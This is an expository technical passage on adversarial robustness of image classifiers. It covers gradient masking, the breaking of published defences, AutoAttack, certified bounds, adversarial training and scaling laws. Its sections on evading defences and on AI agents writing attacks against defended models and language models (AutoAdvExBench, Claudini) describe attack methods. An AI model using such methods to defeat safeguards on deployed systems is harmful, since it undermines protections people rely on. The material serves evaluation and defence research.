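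A decisive experiment would reduce interference in a real classifier without changing its training pictures or its clean accuracy. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, the classifier should remain easy to attack, and a new network should still be able to learn from its relabelled adversarial examples. Robust accuracy should rise sharply if interference is the main cause. Widening the layers is only a rough substitute, because a wider network may store more features. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, trained in the standard way, was hardly more robust to PGD than the narrow one. A more practical test would be to train a network on the filtered pictures and measure its superposition with a sparse autoencoder. If it became more robust with no drop in superposition, that would favour the data explanation.

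## How a weak attack makes a classifier look robust

Testing any of these explanations means measuring robust accuracy. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, and a weak attack can give one that is far too high because it misses adversarial examples. Many defences published in the 2010s stopped gradient attacks from working without making the classifier much more robust. The usual cause was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist.

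### How gradients mislead

One form of masking occurs when tiny cross-entropy gradients round to zero, which can happen without changing the classifier's answers. If the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog are all multiplied by 200, the ranking stays the same, but the probability of "cat" comes within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1. Standard 32-bit numbers cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores exactly 1 for cat and 0 for the others. The gradient is then zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

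In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) whose input gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predicted classes, made the same attack much more effective.

Preprocessing can also hide the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. The values 108 and 109 both become 96, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But 113 becomes 128, so an attacker can change the rounded value by 32 levels by raising the original pixel from 108 by only 5. The attacker can't find this change by following the gradient.

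Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each picture at random or switching off random units in the network. The gradient from one run applies only to that run's random choices, so a perturbation tuned to it may fail on the next run. Others pass the picture through a long series of computations. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change from every stage, and if each of 100 stages halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left.

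Finally, a gradient can be correct but useless because the loss curves sharply. It may point up a small bump next to the image and away from a much higher region further off. Networks trained on one-step adversarial examples sometimes develop a loss surface like this, which defeats FGSM but not PGD.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine had evidence of robustness to white-box attacks but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defences' designers had set.

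Their main technique replaces a missing gradient with an approximate one. Preprocessing is supposed to leave a picture looking much the same, so each output value should change by roughly as much as its pixel does. The evaluator therefore runs the real preprocessing on the forward pass, but computes the gradient on the backward pass as if the preprocessing had changed nothing. In the rounding example, the evaluator can then tell whether to push 108 up or down, and after a few steps the value crosses the threshold at 112. If the preprocessing changes the picture more drastically, the evaluator can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it. The approximation makes each attack step slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless.

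Against defences that use randomness, the evaluator computes the gradient several times at the same image, with new random choices each time, and steps along the average. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce the accuracy of one defence, which switched off random units, to 0%. Its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. When a defence involves a long computation, an evaluator can approximate the backward pass or search only among images that the computation leaves unchanged.

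| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compress the picture or rebuild it from patches | Over 60% | 0% |
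| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Cleans the picture with a long computation | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack on the full range of random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The second row shows that masking can reduce a network's robustness as well as exaggerate it. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, more than it did with the encoding added. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

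The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not lower either one's accuracy below the reported figure.

### An attack that uses no gradients

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained on PGD examples with a max-norm budget of 0.3, is a less obvious case because nobody designed it to hide its gradients. When they attacked it with ℓ2 PGD, they found almost no adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5. This was suspicious because changes of that size can make a person see a different digit. They suggested that the first layer was responsible. It had learned to treat pixels below a threshold as blank, so its output is flat there and the gradient is zero.

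In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the network with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. The attack starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping the answer wrong. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack but only 37% under the Boundary Attack. At that budget, it classified 35% of images correctly under every attack tested.

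The median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network was 1.4, about the same as turning two blank pixels fully black. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD results had implied a median above 5. The median for an ordinary network was 1.1, so most of the apparent robustness was not real.

The network was indeed robust to max-norm attacks, and still classified 88% of digits correctly under all those that Schott and colleagues tried at a budget of 0.3. Thresholding the pixels protects against attacks of that size, since a change of 0.3 cannot turn blank paper into solid ink. A network that only rounded every pixel to black or white classified 64% correctly, while an ordinary network classified none.

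### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack has more chances to raise the loss, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows. Examples made for another network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67% accuracy, while its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
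- **An attack with no budget fails on some images.** Such an attacker could replace the picture altogether, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- **A larger budget does not help.** It allows everything that the smaller one did and more.

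An evaluator who ran only some of these checks could easily have missed the problem with the MNIST network. In the ℓ2 tests, accuracy was 96% under a one-step attack, 96% under random noise and 94% on examples transferred from other networks. All three were weaker than the iterative gradient attack, as they should be. The Boundary Attack's success and PGD's failure at very large budgets were the results that pointed to the problem.

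Passing all five checks does not prove robustness either. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing test must include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is final by someone who knows exactly how it works. They also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and the people testing a defence are often the people who invented it. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack provides a minimum standard that leaves them no settings to choose. It runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail:

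1. APGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, raises the cross-entropy.
2. A targeted version of APGD raises a different loss, making a separate attempt for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
3. FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target labels.
4. Square Attack uses random search. It submits up to 5,000 altered pictures and sees only the model's scores.

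APGD's first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. Early steps therefore explore the allowed range, and later ones refine the best image. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement.

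The second attack's loss is designed to prevent the numerical problem described above. The untargeted form is

DLR = −(true label's logit − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For the cat picture, it equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or −0.5. If the logits are 200 times larger, it equals −200/400, which is still −0.5, while the logit margin goes from −1 to −200. Like the margin, the DLR loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

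Across 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss and 54.0% under APGD with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the result of a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation. The table compares the robust accuracy, in percent, of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with that of models by Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2020), and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

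| Model | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Attacked with cross-entropy alone, the Pang model would have looked like the most robust of the four, although it had no robustness. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples and random search beat every gradient attack, which is the second warning sign. The adversarially trained Mądry model lost only three points.

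AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside the AutoAttack figure. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, describes a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

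### The same mistakes in newer defences

Diffusion purification is the most prominent recent defence to score well and then fail. It adds noise to a picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation with it. The process is random and has many steps, which makes two of the errors that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 easy to make. According to Talluri, early tests computed the gradients through the denoising steps incorrectly and ran the random process too few times. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors in 2025, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several runs. Talluri also reports that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

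Simple preprocessing still fails in the same way on new kinds of model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 8.3% when the attack approximated the gradient through the compression. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attack averaged over two noise samples per step. The samples were small (the uncertainty range for the 8.3% is roughly 2% to 17%), but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

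*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier whose internal reference points jump abruptly when its first guess about a picture changes. Wang warns that an ordinary gradient attack would overstate the classifier's robustness, and therefore runs AutoAttack and also attacks several smoother substitute models. This is better practice than in most of the 2018 papers, though an attack by someone with no stake in the defence would be stronger evidence.

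### AI agents as evaluators

Testing a defence mostly involves reading code, finding what blocks the gradient and writing an attack, so AI agents can do some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do it on 51 defences with their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear exercises for students. An agent breaks a defence if its attack cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

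The agent works in four stages. It gets the defended model to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extends the attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. In one case, the agent got past a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient unrelated to the defence. When a gradient did not help the attack, the agent never found the right fix, and finding it is the most important skill against masking. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a machine-learning library.

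Scores rose within months. In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research-code defences and 79% of the exercises, and that several agents combined broke 37% and 87%. These figures are from mid-2025, and current agents can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

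### Certified lower bounds

A certified method avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. One approach sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each pixel must stay within ε of its original value, which limits the range of each unit in the first layer. Those ranges limit the next layer's, and so on up to the logits. If the true label's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other label, the image is safe. The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the calculation ignores that many units depend on the same pixels. Some safe images therefore fail the test, so the share that passes is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

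The two bounds nearly meet for one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison that was trained to be easy to certify. AutoAttack left 93.96% of the test images correctly classified, and the certificate covers 93.32%, so only 64 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. The attack used by the model's designers had left 96.38% correctly classified. The gap between the bounds is usually wider. Schott and colleagues proved that their MNIST model withstood ℓ2 perturbations of 0.69 on average, but the best attacks needed a median of 2.3. As of 2020, certified defences also lagged well behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A certificate is only as reliable as the software that computes it, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

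## Training a classifier on its own adversarial examples

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences against strong attacks, including those of Athalye and colleagues. It repeatedly attacks the classifier throughout training and corrects it on the images each attack produces.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

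minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. If the average worst-case loss came close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation would fool the network. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, long before deep learning.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation, so the inner maximum has an exact formula. The attack lowers the true class's score s by ε‖w‖₁, which makes the loss under attack ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s)). To make this loss small, training has to raise s without letting ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, grow too much.

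A deep network has no such formula, so each weight update has two stages:

1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD on each one, from a random start, against the current weights.
2. Compute the weight gradient at the attacked images, with their correct labels, and take an ordinary training step.

The perturbations are then out of date, because the weights have changed, and the next batch needs a fresh attack.

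The attacked picture for the four-pixel classifier is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), and its score is −0.35. The table compares two updates to the classifier's weights. Each subtracts a tenth of the weight gradient, computed at the original picture in one case and at the attacked picture in the other.

| | Before | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the unaltered picture | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.345 |
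| Sum of the absolute weights | 6.500 | 6.521 | 6.506 |
| Score under the worst attack, ε = 0.1 | −0.350 | −0.318 | −0.306 |

The adversarial step raises the score more because the loss is steeper at the attacked picture. It also adds less to the absolute values of the weights, which determine how far an attacker can push the score back down. After either step, the classifier still misclassifies the picture under attack. Real training takes many thousands of steps.

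### What Danskin's theorem justifies

The second stage treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and a single perturbation δ* maximises the loss. Under these conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at x + δ*. Because δ* already maximises the loss, adjusting it after a small change in the weights would raise the loss very little.

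Real networks break these conditions. Mądry and colleagues point out that common units such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have a point where the gradient jumps, and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They also say the theorem covers the gradient at any inner maximum, which is too broad when several perturbations tie. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and a loss of δθ, and an attacker can choose δ = 1 or δ = −1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 the two choices tie, and a step that lowers the loss for one raises it for the other, so any step increases the worst-case loss.

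Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but near-ties are not. PGD runs from different starting points ended at widely separated perturbations with almost the same loss. The best evidence that the method works therefore comes from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, where the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

The theorem does not justify this training when the attack falls far short of the maximum loss. A weak attack's loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training can reduce it either by making the network robust or by making the attack miss adversarial examples that still exist.

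### One-step training and label leaking

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained their MNIST maxout network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean digits and the loss on FGSM examples. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

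Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet, using 50 machines. They attacked half of each batch of 32 images with a single step towards the least likely label. A network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image, up to 16 levels. Against one-step attacks with a budget of 16, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points.

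Iterative attacks removed nearly all of that gain. Under the iterative attack aimed at the least likely label, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, classifying 23.2% correctly compared with 25.9%.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples made with the true label, it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image, so a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that did not use the true label. They found that the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels,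 but only 79 out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3, too few to have been noticed.

They recommended against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. They also tried training on examples from iterative attacks, saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

### PGD training on CIFAR-10

A year later, Mądry and colleagues got adversarial training with an iterative attack to work on smaller images. They attacked every CIFAR-10 training picture with seven PGD steps of two levels each, starting from a random point and keeping each pixel value within 8 levels of the original. The table gives the accuracy of their wide network after three kinds of training.

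| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is a sign of label leaking, and it has no robustness to PGD. It is less accurate than the ordinary network on both clean images and PGD examples. The PGD-trained network resists both attacks but misclassifies about one in eight clean images. FGSM training works better at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

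Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave every digit the same label, although networks of the same size could learn to classify clean digits well. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider cut the average loss on attacked training pictures from 1.11 to 0.0218. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true label, so the wide network had almost solved the min-max problem on its training set. Accuracy on attacked test pictures rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wide network evidently had enough capacity, but its robustness did not carry over well to new pictures. Much of the later progress came from training on more pictures.

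### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

PGD training takes a lot of computation, so researchers remained interested in one-step training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a network trained on one-step examples can become steadily more robust to PGD, then lose nearly all of that robustness within a single pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. It happens when training changes the loss surface so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless corner of the box, while damaging perturbations remain elsewhere inside it.

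Wong and colleagues made a small change to the attack to prevent this. It starts at a random point in the box, takes one sign step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, the step is 10 levels. A pixel value that starts at −8 relative to the original and has a positive gradient ends at +2, while one that starts at −2 or above ends at +8. The average change is about 6.9 levels instead of 8, and the network trains on perturbations inside the box as well as at its corners. Larger steps, such as 2ε, brought the collapse back. As a safeguard, they also tested the network with PGD on a few training images during training, and stopped when its accuracy on them dropped sharply.

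Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with the random start still collapses at larger perturbation budgets. They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller on average, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. They added a penalty that keeps the input gradient at the image aligned with the gradient at a random point nearby, which reduces the curvature directly.

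### The price in gradient passes

Here, a pass means one forward and one backward run of a batch through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update, and training with K attack steps needs K + 1. The table lists these counts with RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Passes per update | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
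| Ordinary | 1 | 28 layers, wide | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| "Free" training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1, shared | 34 layers, wide | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| One step from a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 2 | 18 layers | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Seven PGD steps (Mądry and colleagues) | 8 | 34 layers, wide | 87.14% | 44.04% |

One-step training came within a percentage point of PGD training on a much smaller network, so it achieved most of the robustness reached in 2017 with a quarter of the passes. PGD training is still the standard, partly because it is less likely to collapse, and it now usually uses ten steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for such an update at nine times that of an ordinary one. This is lower than the count of eleven passes would suggest, probably because an attack step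 does not need the weight gradients.

Most of the training can also use a weaker attack that takes less compute, if a stronger attack is used at the end. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on half-size pictures with one attack step, then briefly on full-size pictures with three. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 52.5%. Using three steps in the first stage as well doubled that stage's compute but did not change the accuracy, while using only one step in the second stage lowered it to 50.6%.

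### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, correctly classifies 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% under attack. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no newer models. A different model ranks first in Bunzel's own tables, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. It adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and an attack that approximated the gradient through that operation cut its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operation.

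Two comparisons within the leaderboard help to separate the causes of the rise from 44% to 74%. The first holds the training data fixed. Three networks trained with the same 100 million generated pictures reached 58.50% with 18 layers, 63.38% with 28 wide layers and 66.10% with 70 still wider ones. The second holds the network fixed, at 70 layers:

| Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
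|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The generated pictures come from models that imitate CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Other training details also changed between these rows, so the data doesn't account for every point of difference. Still, the best result came from fewer but better pictures, which suggests that quality matters as well as quantity.

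Better training methods have helped too. On RobustBench, the 34-layer design that scored 44.04% in 2017 has since reached 58.04% without extra pictures, and an 18-layer network has reached 52.48%. Networks trained with plain PGD, however, still score about what they did in 2017. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary PGD training as its baseline, with which an 18-layer network reached 85.04% on clean pictures and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Adding a method that rescales the network's internal signals raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test.

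The highest ImageNet score that Bunzel lists is 62.12% robust accuracy, with 78.80% clean, at a budget of 4/255. This model uses the same extra operation as the one whose score fell on CIFAR-10, so its true figure may be a little lower. Wang and colleagues had already reported a higher result outside the leaderboard, 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, using the captions in place of class labels. The training took about 12 times the computation of the previous best model, which had reached 59.6%. They estimated that training entirely on full-size pictures with strong attacks would have multiplied the computation by another 20.

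In the smaller runs, a larger network helped little without more training data. Moving from the medium-sized to the large network added 0.2 points of robust accuracy with the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images, but 2.2 points with a set ten times as large. The largest model was also more robust than earlier models to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, although it was trained only against max-norm attacks.

### Scaling laws

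Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted the resulting loss with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Poor generated pictures raise both B and E.

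The fit implies that extra computation is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the network should have about 9 times as many weights and train on about 11 times as many pictures. The previous best model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more pictures, scored 71.59%, almost a point higher. Applying the same rules at a larger scale, with 300 million different generated pictures and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the 73.71% model.

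The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated data. Bartoldson and colleagues link this limit to attacks that change what people see in the picture. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The short-range predictions have a strong record, since they led to a new best model. The ceiling is much less certain because it rests on an extrapolation across a factor of hundreds of millions in computation, from one family of networks and one training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and designs, which could change the constants.

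### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training has nearly always lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs, although the gains on MNIST in 2014 suggested that it might improve accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which this drop is unavoidable.

Each input in their problem has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of measurement. One strong measurement equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the remaining weak measurements is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. With 10,000 weak measurements and η = 0.03, their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong measurement alone.

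Suppose an attacker can change every measurement by up to 2η, or 0.06. This barely affects the strong measurement, but it can move the mean of each weak one from η to −η, so that the weak measurements look exactly like those of the other class. Without an attacker, the inputs whose strong measurement is +1 while the weak ones lean towards −1 are the 5% of −1 inputs whose strong measurement is wrong. A classifier that is 99% accurate on each class can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must answer −1 on the rest. Under attack, 95% of the +1 inputs look the same way, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy to about 19%. The general proof covers the remaining inputs and gives the same limit. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is 95% accurate with or without the attacker.

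The proof applies to every possible classifier, with any amount of training data, but it concerns an artificial problem in which the attacker can make one class look like the other. Photographs may not resemble that problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between pictures of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest training pairs from different classes were about 0.2 apart in the max norm, over three times the 0.063 at which their boxes of allowed perturbations would touch. A function that is constant throughout each box could therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those pictures.

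This shows that the CIFAR-10 pictures do not force a trade-off, but it does not show that any training method can find such a function, or that the function would work on new pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that fits both findings. It proves that training on perturbed examples can raise the error on ordinary ones even when a perfect predictor exists, because a limited sample is not enough to determine that predictor. More data should therefore reduce the added error. The leaderboard is consistent with this, since clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30 between the 2017 model and the current best one.

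Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure how much clean accuracy the robust models still lose. CIFAR-100, in the third row, is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Average gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
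| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Matching models by design gives the fairer comparison, because the best ordinary models often also differ from the robust ones in size and training data. About half of the matches are approximate. Using only exact matches narrows the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points but changes the other gaps by half a point or less. Only two robust models beat their counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

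The average includes many old models, and newer ones do better. On unattacked images, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. That model is right 99.5% of the time, so the ten average about 13 times as many mistakes.

Changes to the training method have recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean and attacked pictures, then merges their weights. On ImageNet, this raised a 50-layer network's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly improved its robustness. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one raises clean accuracy more. One such pair on RobustBench classifies 95.23% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, more than any single network near the top of the list, but its robust accuracy is 68.06%, over five points below the record.

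## Why a classifier can be confident where a person is not

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure how often a classifier is right, but not how confident it is in each answer. Confidence matters because software often uses it to decide whether to act on an answer or pass the picture to a person. It can be badly misleading after an attack, as when the classifier labeled the panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Classifiers also give confident labels to pictures in which a person sees nothing recognizable.

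### A score relative to the other labels

Since softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, the confidence can be written in terms of them. If the top logit exceeds the others by d₁, d₂ and so on, it is

1 / (1 + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …)

The table shows what happens to the earlier cat, dog and frog example when the logits change.

| Logits | Change | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | None | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
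| 2, 6, 0 | Dog raised by 5 | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| 4, 2, 0 | All doubled | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Raising a single logit by 5 moves "dog" from second place to first, with a probability of 98%. Doubling the original three logits adds no information about the picture and leaves the ranking unchanged, yet the top probability rises from 66.5% to 86.7%. A picture of a bicycle contains little that the network associates with any of the animals, so it might lower all three logits, but if they fell equally, the probabilities would not change. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, with no share for "none of these", so the top probability can never fall below one-third.

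### Why attacks produce confident mistakes

Two labels are tied at the point where the classifier's prediction changes, so neither can have a probability above 50% there. An attack that seeks the smallest successful perturbation, such as FAB, ends close to that point and usually produces a low-confidence mistake. FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, which keeps rising after the label changes.

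The loss gradient with respect to the logits grows as the attack makes the true label less probable. If the true label is "cat" and the logits for cat, dog and frog have reached 2, 6 and 0, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of −0.982 for the cat logit, compared with −0.335 at the original logits. The rates for dog and frog are now +0.980 and +0.002, so the attack acts almost entirely to widen the gap between the dog and cat logits. If an attack starts from the original logits and each step lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1, the first step flips the label, with 66.5% for "dog". The second step raises "dog" to 90.9% and the third to 97.6%.

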